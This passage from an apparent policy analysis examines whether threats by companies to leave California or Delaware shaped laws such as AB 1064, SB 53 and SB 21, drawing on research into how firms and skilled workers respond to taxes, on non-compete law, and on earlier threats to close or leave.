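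The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reprints Newsom's full message, which contains nothing about companies leaving. He wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and he wanted young people to learn to use AI safely. He had just signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and he promised to work on another bill the next year.

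Newsom's reason closely resembles the industry's main argument. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had told legislators that AB 1064 "effectively BANS access of anyone under 18 to general-purpose AI". Its example was weight-loss tips, which are harmless to most people but could encourage someone with an eating disorder. A chatbot can't detect the disorder unless the user mentions it, but its operator would be liable anyway. In the coalition's view, operators could comply safely only by excluding everyone under 18.

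The industry's argument therefore either persuaded Newsom or gave him a convenient public reason. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a statement from the bill's sponsor, blames a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Neither Newsom's message nor the sponsor's statement is evidence that fear of companies leaving decided the outcome, though Newsom may have had reasons he didn't put in writing.

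Leaving California would not have exempted a company from AB 1064. The bill regulated which chatbots children could use, so a company in Austin with users in California would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco. By late 2026 California required independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and let injured children sue. The state probably would not have adopted these measures if it had given in to threats of departure a year earlier.

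### From the Meta report to SB 21

Delaware acted much faster than California. CNBC (2025) obtained records of the governor's meetings, and Spotlight Delaware (2025) and WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation* covered the public debate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports that Meta may leave; Dropbox announces a move to Nevada |
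| February 1 | Governor Matt Meyer meets legislators and lawyers from firms that have represented Meta, Musk and Tesla |
| February 2 | Meyer invites two Meta officials and two more lawyers to a second meeting |
| February 9 | Meyer says on television that changes are coming within weeks |
| February 17 | Legislators introduce SB 21 |
| Mid-March | The Senate passes an amended version without opposition |
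| March 25 | The House passes it by 32 votes to 7, and Meyer signs it |
| February 27, 2026 | The Delaware Supreme Court upholds it |

SB 21 makes it easier for insiders to do business with their own company. In the earlier example, a controlling shareholder sold a start-up to the company for $500 million. A company used to need approval from both its independent directors and its other shareholders to avoid a court's review of whether such a deal was fair. SB 21 requires only one of these approvals for most deals, but still requires both when the controller buys out all the other shareholders. If a deal qualifies, a court can't cancel it or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty.

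The law also defines a controlling shareholder as someone with at least half the votes, or a third plus a managerial role. Musk had 21.9% of Tesla's votes when the board approved his 2018 pay plan, and McCormick found that he controlled the company for that deal. That stake would be too small under the new definition. Some lawyers argued that courts could still use the older, looser test in other cases. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), a law firm's note, says the justices may see the new definition as replacing the older test entirely.

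SB 21 also limits which company records shareholders can demand when they suspect wrongdoing. This mattered to Meta because shareholders had been using such demands to investigate it and might have sued its directors for billions of dollars. The new rules on insiders' deals also covered past deals, unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025. Representative Frank Burns told the House that two investigations of Meta could continue, but that the matters under investigation could "never be brought to bear". The House voted down his amendment to prevent this.

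Delaware's leaders said openly that they wanted to keep companies. "Our goal is to have companies stay here, not leave here," Representative Krista Griffith said during the debate. She opposed letting each company choose whether to adopt the new rules because she thought the extra steps would encourage more companies to leave. Together with the governor's meetings, her remarks are much stronger evidence that the warnings influenced lawmakers than anything in California.

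It is harder to show that Meta in particular got what it asked for. The state bar association's Corporation Law Council normally drafts changes to Delaware's corporate law, but this time others did, including Leo Strine, a former chief justice whose firm was representing Zuckerberg in another matter, and a firm whose clients include Musk and Tesla. Another drafter, William Chandler, was among those Meyer invited on February 2.

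None of this shows what Meta's officials asked for, if they asked for anything. When someone requested emails that mentioned the company, the governor's office withheld some of the records, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025). Meyer's spokeswoman said he was not "doing the bidding of any billionaire".

A warning that Walmart might leave Delaware may have helped SB 21 pass. *MAGA offers corporations cover to flee Delaware* (Hoffman, 2025) reported that corporate lawyers told legislators in late February that Walmart and other large companies were considering leaving. Hoffman's sources said this warning spurred the legislature to act, but SB 21 already existed when the lawyers gave it. The warning could still have sped up the bill and made departures look like more than a grievance of Musk and his friends. It's unclear how seriously Walmart considered leaving.

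### Rutledge and what followed

A shareholder challenged SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. He argued that it took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies for unfair deals, and that it destroyed a claim he already had. The justices unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that the court could still hear such claims under a different standard of review, and that the legislature could apply the standard to past deals because it had clearly said so and had a legitimate purpose.

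The ruling settled whether Delaware could change its law under pressure from departing companies, but not whether that was wise. The state had hired Strine's firm, Wachtell Lipton, to defend the law for a flat fee of $100,000, according to Spotlight Delaware. The firm had charged Twitter $90 million for about four months' work on its sale to Musk. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, suggested that the firm saw the cheap work as a service to its corporate clients.

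Meyer said after the ruling that "SB-21 is working", and the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Issues Statement* (2026) supports this with figures on new businesses, but those figures are weak evidence. The Delaware Department of State's *DOS Incorporation Report 5.18.26* (2026) shows that the number of corporations in Delaware rose by about 24,000, or 6%, in 2025. SB 21 didn't change the laws that govern limited liability companies and partnerships, but their number also rose by 6%, so something else probably caused most of the growth.

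Large companies kept leaving Delaware after SB 21 passed, including Coinbase and Dell, and departures sped up in early 2026. Meta has stayed, and the law removed one of its likely reasons for leaving, but Zuckerberg may never have decided to leave.

Delaware may soon limit shareholders' rights again. On November 9, 2026, the bar association's Corporation Law Council published *White Paper and Discussion Draft for Revisions to the Delaware Law* (2026), which proposes limits on nonbinding shareholder proposals, such as requests for a report on AI safety. Shareholders could put at most three such proposals a year to a company worth $100 billion or more, and none to a company worth less than $30 billion. To make a proposal, a shareholder would need $250,000 of stock, or $1 million together with up to nine others. Newly listed companies, including Anthropic if it lists after such a law takes effect,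 would have five years without these proposals unless their charters allowed them sooner.

The draft is at most weak evidence that Delaware is still adjusting its law to keep up with Texas. It gives boards some of the protection that Texas offers, but the council's stated reason is the federal plan to repeal the existing rule on proposals, which would leave a gap in every state. The draft is also less demanding of shareholders than the Texas law in one respect, since it doesn't require them to solicit the holders of two-thirds of the votes.

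### Why Delaware was more exposed

Leaving Delaware is cheap and doesn't require anyone to move, so a company's threat to leave is credible. The state is also unusually dependent on revenue from these companies. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, it collected $2.03 billion from incorporation, according to the Department of State. That was about 30% of the $6.69 billion in general revenue reported by DEFAC (2026), the state's forecasting council.

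Higher figures are common. *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) puts the share at more than a third of the operating budget. Some estimates of this size may include indirect income, such as taxes on the law firms that serve these companies. The franchise tax on corporations alone brought in $1.32 billion, about a fifth of general revenue, and most of the other direct income came from limited liability companies and partnerships.

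No single company matters much to Delaware's incorporation revenue, because the franchise tax is capped at $250,000 a year. The state would have to lose about 81 companies paying the maximum to lose 1% of that revenue. State leaders feared that the first departures might lead to more. Bryan Townsend, who sponsored SB 21 in the Senate, compared the situation to a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because others are doing so. If enough lawyers and investors stop treating Delaware as the default, the state could lose companies that had no complaint about it.

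California also depends on technology companies, mostly through the income tax their employees and investors pay. Personal income tax supplies more than half of the state's general revenue, and high earners pay a large share of it. An employee who makes $2.5 million from selling shares can owe California more in one year than Meta pays Delaware in franchise tax. California could therefore lose far more than Delaware if a large developer left and took its staff with it.

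But the state keeps that tax as long as the employees stay, wherever the company incorporates or puts its head office. A developer would have to persuade thousands of people to move before California lost much of it. Newsom and the legislature therefore had less reason than Delaware's leaders to expect a loss, even though they had more at stake.

### Asking Washington instead

A developer that dislikes California's AI law, SB 53, can ask the federal government to override it, which is called preemption. Preemption could free a San Francisco lab from SB 53 without requiring it to move staff or give up customers. It could also override similar laws in New York and Illinois, which a company can't do by moving to Texas.

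Federal efforts to block state AI laws have had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, originally a ten-year ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win its cases to block any.

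Lobbying was still aimed at Congress in September 2026, when *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reported heavy spending in favor of a national framework that would override state rules. SB 53 was still in force, and in November Newsom was seeking to strengthen it.

The largest such group, Leading the Future, has more than $100 million, according to the Public Press. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, so it can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law and was running for Congress.

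OpenAI itself had asked California in August to toughen SB 53. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent because the company wants to help write the rules wherever they are made. That seems right, although Brockman's donations are not the company's.

These sums are large next to SB 53's fines, but the donors are trying to influence many laws, including ones not yet written. Meta put another $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support California candidates who favor the technology industry. A company that expected to leave the state would have little reason to spend so much on its legislative elections.

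## What does research say about how easily companies and skilled staff move?

Taxes push some companies and well-paid people from one state to another, but the numbers are small. Company moves account for fewer than one in fifty of the jobs California loses. The main studies cover taxes and ordinary businesses, not AI developers or safety laws. Their results apply only partly to AI safety bills, because a company can lower some taxes by moving its staff, but a law covering products offered in California would still apply after the move.

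### How often companies leave California

Between 1992 and 2006, businesses that left California took about 25,000 jobs a year with them, and businesses that arrived brought about 16,000. The annual net loss was 0.05% of the state's 18 million jobs. *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006* (Kolko, 2010), a study for the Public Policy Institute of California, used a database of individual business sites to separate moves from other causes of job loss. Sites that closed accounted for 65.1% of lost jobs, sites that shrank for 33.3%, and moves out of state for 1.7%. The share from moves was at most 2.3% in any year.

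Geography explains part of this. A firm in Delaware can move a few miles into Pennsylvania and keep its staff, and moves caused 4.5% of Delaware's job losses. California's big cities are far from Oregon, Nevada and Arizona. Kolko concluded that very few Californian businesses could leave without replacing most of their workforce. That would be a much bigger problem for an AI laboratory than for a warehouse.

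Headquarters move more often than other sites, and more of them have been leaving California. *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from the same institute, counted about 240 departures in 2011 and more than 400 in 2021. Arrivals fell from almost 230 to just under 200. Over the whole period, California lost a net 1,250 headquarters, or 2.3% of the more than 53,000 it had, and 83,200 headquarters jobs, or 3.6%. Entrepreneurs launched 23,800 new headquarters in the state over the same years, about 19 times the net loss.

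The companies that left tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation, which gives some support to opponents of California's rules. But the companies kept their other Californian branches, and those branches did not shrink compared with the branches of companies that stayed. Tesla and SpaceX also kept operations in California when they moved their headquarters to Texas. The data end in 2021, before the AI boom, and the last two years include the pandemic, when many executives were rethinking where they needed an office.

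### What a tax rise does to companies

Economists describe responses to taxes with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

*State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) estimates how strongly companies respond to state taxes. It uses Census Bureau records from 1977 to 2011 on firms with at least 100 employees and sites in two or more states. Some of these firms pay corporate income tax. In others, such as partnerships, the owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. When a state raised its corporate rate, only the first group cut back, so a local recession or some other change in the state is unlikely to have been the cause.

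A rise of one percentage point in the corporate tax rate reduced the number of sites these corporations had in the state by 0.52%, and employment at their existing sites by about 0.4%. If the corporations had 10,000 offices, shops and factories in a state that raised its rate from 7% to 8%, they would end up with about 52 fewer. Roughly half of those would reappear in other states where the same companies already operate, and the rest would close for good or go abroad.

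Giroud and Rauh point out that companies with sites in several states can shift work between them more cheaply than other companies can. Their sample is therefore a reasonable match for AI developers, which mostly have offices in several states. But the estimate is an average over millions of records, and a change of 0.52% has no clear meaning for a single laboratory, so we can't use it to predict what five or six frontier developers will do.

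### What a tax rise does to skilled people

AI researchers have a lot in common with the "star scientists" studied in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017). These are the 5% of American inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. Patent applications include inventors' home addresses, so Moretti and Wilson could follow them from state to state between 1977 and 2010. They compared changes in the number of moves between each pair of states with changes in the two states' taxes.

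Moretti and Wilson found an elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. If 100 star scientists a year were moving from one state to another, and after-tax pay in the second state rose by 1% compared with the first, about 102 would move each year in the long run. The effect on a state's total number of star scientists is smaller, about 0.4% a year, because most of them stay put whatever happens to taxes. New York cut its tax on the top 1% of earners from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, and they estimate that this brought in about three extra star scientists a year. After ten years, that would be 30 people, or 2.6% of New York's total.

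Companies also moved scientists between states. When a state let corporations keep 10% more of their profits after tax, the average company with laboratories in several states increased that state's share of its star scientists by 0.7 percentage points. University and government scientists did not respond to either tax.

These are responses to changes in taxes. California's taxes were high compared with other states' throughout the period, but scientists kept moving there. Moretti and Wilson attribute this to established clusters such as Silicon Valley and San Diego's biotechnology industry. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also chose San Francisco even though Texas had no personal income tax.

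In November 2012, California voters approved Proposition 30, which raised income tax on high earners by up to three percentage points and brought the top rate to 13.3%. *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (Rauh and Shyu, 2019) used state tax records to measure how many of them left. Among people earning more than $5 million, the share leaving rose from 1.5% to 2.125%. Across all 66,936 taxpayers in the new top bracket, the tax led to about 535 extra departures, an estimate that gives more weight to people with higher incomes.

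People who stayed also reported less income. Their elasticity was between 2.5 and 3.2, meaning that their reported income would fall by 2.5% to 3.2% if the tax let them keep 1% less of each additional dollar. For someone with $4.15 million of taxable income, the average in the group, that is about $104,000 to $133,000. They may have worked less or arranged their affairs differently. Within two years, departures and lower reported income had together cost California 60.9% of the extra revenue it would otherwise have collected, with departures making up less than a tenth of that loss.

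Even the small effect on departures is disputed. Varner, Young and Prohofsky studied the same tax records in 2018 and found almost no migration in response to higher taxes. A large tax rise probably causes at most a few extra departures from California for every thousand top earners.

### Why AI developers cluster around San Francisco

Researchers and laboratories both benefit from clustering in one place. A researcher who specializes in training very large models has few possible employers in most cities but several in the San Francisco area, so she can join a risky start-up there knowing that if it fails, she can find another job without moving. An employer that suddenly needs ten such specialists can find them there too. SpaceX gave this hiring advantage as its reason for keeping xAI's engineers in Palo Alto.

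A field can stay for decades in the places where its first experts lived. Moretti and Wilson cite earlier research finding that the three main American biotechnology clusters formed where the field's star scientists already lived. Semiconductors and computer science followed similar patterns. This historical evidence doesn't prove that AI will stay where it is, but it suggests that a rival city would need to attract a group of leading researchers at about the same time.

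Investors are another attraction of the Bay Area, where PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026) describes a "unique mix of talent, capital, and risk-taking." Competition between investors there pushes up the price of start-up shares, so founders can raise more money while giving up less of the company. PitchBook adds that skilled people may move to where the investment is, which makes it hard to tell whether the talent or the capital came first.

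American start-ups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and Bay Area companies received $319 billion of it, or about 77%, according to GeekWire's *Venture funding drops in Seattle region as AI boom reshapes startup world*. AI companies accounted for 86% of the national total. In 2025, Bay Area companies received $126 billion in AI venture funding, 60% of the world total, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026).

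OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of the roughly $366 billion that California start-ups had raised in 2026 by August 20, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). The state's total was more than three times what the other 49 states raised together, so California would still have been well ahead of them combined without its two biggest AI developers.

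Staff are also less geographically concentrated than funding, because a San Francisco developer that raises $10 billion may spend most of it on chips in Texas or Indiana. Local investors matter less to a company once it is large. OpenAI has raised much of its money from Microsoft, near Seattle, and SoftBank, in Tokyo, and both would presumably still invest if it moved to Austin. Access to investors therefore better explains where founders start companies than where large developers stay.

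California law may also help. Since 1872, the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a rival for some time after leaving. It makes exceptions, such as when an owner sells a business. Since 2024, the law has also covered agreements signed in other states. Texas courts enforce non-competes if their length, area and scope are reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

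Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread useful knowledge between companies. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this idea and found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays a role and not just local culture. But outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, even though the ban covers them too. The ban seems to matter mainly in industries where people already have good reasons to switch.

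Michigan provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1985 its legislature repealed a similar ban on non-compete agreements, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that after the repeal, Michigan's inventors changed employers less often than inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes.

California's ban on non-compete agreements gives an AI developer a reason to move to Austin, where it could use non-competes to stop new employees from taking what they know to a competitor. But the ban gives it a stronger reason to stay, because its San Francisco researchers would be free to join OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as soon as it announced the move.

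### How well the tax studies fit AI law

One check by Moretti and Wilson comes close to testing a law like SB 53. States use formulas to decide how much of a company's profit they can tax. Some formulas count the company's payroll and property in the state, so a company can cut its tax bill by moving scientists out. Others count only sales to customers in the state, so moving scientists doesn't change the bill. In the states that counted only sales, corporate tax had no effect on where star scientists went.

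California has required most companies to use the sales formula since 2013. SB 53 probably works in a similar way, because its main duties apply to a developer that serves Californians, wherever its laboratory is. If companies ignore a tax they can't reduce by moving, they have just as little reason to move because of a safety law that would still apply to them afterward.

This comparison has limits. Giroud and Rauh still found strong effects in states with a "throwback" rule, which California also has. The rule lets a state tax profit from sales to other states where the company has no taxable presence, so being based in a throwback state can raise a company's taxes. Developers also can't be as sure of SB 53's reach as of a tax formula, because no court has ruled on it. A developer that expected to win a case over whether the law still applied after it left California might think a move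 was worth trying.

A slightly higher tax rate also costs a company only slightly more each year, so only the few companies already close to leaving go. SB 53's paperwork is a small cost of the same kind. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models could have cost companies much more. If California banned a company's most valuable model, the company might give up far more to avoid the ban than these elasticities suggest. But moving its laboratory out of the state wouldn't make the model legal there.

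### New companies that start elsewhere

Counts of departures leave out the companies that founders start elsewhere. In Kolko's figures, new sites and growth at existing ones accounted for 99% of the jobs California gained, and moves into the state for 1%. This suggests that where founders start companies affects employment more than moves do, so a law that discouraged founders could do much more damage than one that drove out a few companies.

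AI start-ups are much more spread out than AI funding. The Bay Area had 22% of the world's AI deals in 2025, but 60% of the funding. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market review, similarly finds that AI start-ups have become more spread out across the United States, although the Bay Area still receives more than 70% of North American AI venture funding. Evidently, plenty of founders can build an AI company elsewhere.

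Funding for the newest companies has nevertheless been shifting towards California. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* covers "pre-seed" investment, usually the first outside money a start-up gets. California's share rose from 42.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 52% a year later. SB 53 took effect between those dates. New York's share fell from 14.8% to 8.6%. Austin's start-ups raised $227 million, up from $43.3 million, but Bay Area start-ups raised $1.26 billion.

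These figures cover start-ups in every industry, but only those that use Carta's software. They also can't show how fast California would have grown without SB 53, which exempts nearly all new companies. Still, they are evidence against the prediction that founders would start avoiding the state once it had a frontier AI law.

Established companies can also grow elsewhere without leaving. Meta kept its headquarters in Menlo Park, but the share of its staff who work in California fell from 59% to 44%, according to Fiscal Reality Check's *California's Anchor Firms Are Hiring*. If Meta's total workforce grew by more than about a third in that time, it still added jobs in California, but at a slower rate than elsewhere.

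### Threats to close or leave in other industries

Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, found that American employers threatened to close or move the workplace in 50% of union elections between 1993 and 1995 (*We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA*, 1997). Nearly 12% then shut all or part of the plant before agreeing a first contract with the union, according to her article in *Multinational Monitor* (1997). Within two years of a union victory, 15% had done so, three times the rate that other researchers had found for the late 1980s.

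She repeated the research on more than 400 campaigns from 1998 and 1999. AlterNet's *Offshore Threats Curb Labor Unions* (2000) reports that more than half of employers threatened to close, but only 3% did. That figure probably has a different base from the earlier 12%, which seems to cover only workplaces where the union won. If unions won about four in ten of the elections where employers made threats, 12% of those victories would be about 5% of all the threats, much closer to 3%.

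Employers were more likely to threaten to close when they could more easily carry out the threat. In manufacturing and other mobile industries, 68% made this threat, compared with 38% in industries such as health care and construction, which have to stay near their customers. Unions won 38% of elections where the employer had threatened to close and 51% where it had not. Mobile industries may be harder to unionize anyway, which could explain some of that gap.

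An employer that threatens to close and then wins the union vote has no reason to close, so the low rate of closures doesn't show that the other employers were bluffing. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 likewise left it unclear whether the warnings against the bill were bluffs. Bronfenbrenner's figures are better evidence that threats are easy to make and may work than that companies never mean them.

American labour law also separates threats from predictions. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed employers to predict that a union would force them to close, but only if they relied on objective facts and the cause was outside their control. Employers may not threaten to close as a punishment. This standard doesn't apply to companies lobbying a legislature, but most of the predictions about SB 1047 would probably have failed it, since few of the people who made them named a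 company or gave a cost.

Uber and Lyft made a more specific threat in August 2020, when both said they would suspend rides across California. A state law, AB 5, treated workers as employees unless a company could meet strict tests, and a San Francisco judge had ordered the two companies to apply it to their drivers. Lyft said that changing its business model was "not a switch that can be flipped overnight", Smart Cities Dive reported. Both companies sent messages to riders, including one from Uber with the words "Ridesharing in CA may be suspended", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber and Lyft just avoided a shutdown* (2020).

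An appeals court put the order on hold on August 20, hours before the shutdown was due to begin. Lorena Gonzalez, the legislator who wrote AB 5, accused the companies of "scare tactics", according to ABA Journal's *Uber and Lyft avoid shutdown after court delays injunction*. The companies and their allies spent about $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, which let Uber and Lyft keep treating drivers as contractors. Voters passed it in November, so the companies got what they wanted without suspending service.

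Uber and Lyft's threat was believable because they had pulled out of a city before. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, chose to keep a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and both companies stopped operating there two days later. They returned in 2017, after the state legislature overrode the city's rule. To leave, they only had to switch off their apps in the city, without moving an office or persuading any engineers to relocate.

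An AI developer could block Californian users almost as quickly, but it would lose a far bigger market, since California has about 39 million people and Austin has about a million. It also has less reason to block them, because SB 53 mainly adds paperwork, while AB 5 threatened to raise Uber's and Lyft's costs on every ride they sold in California.
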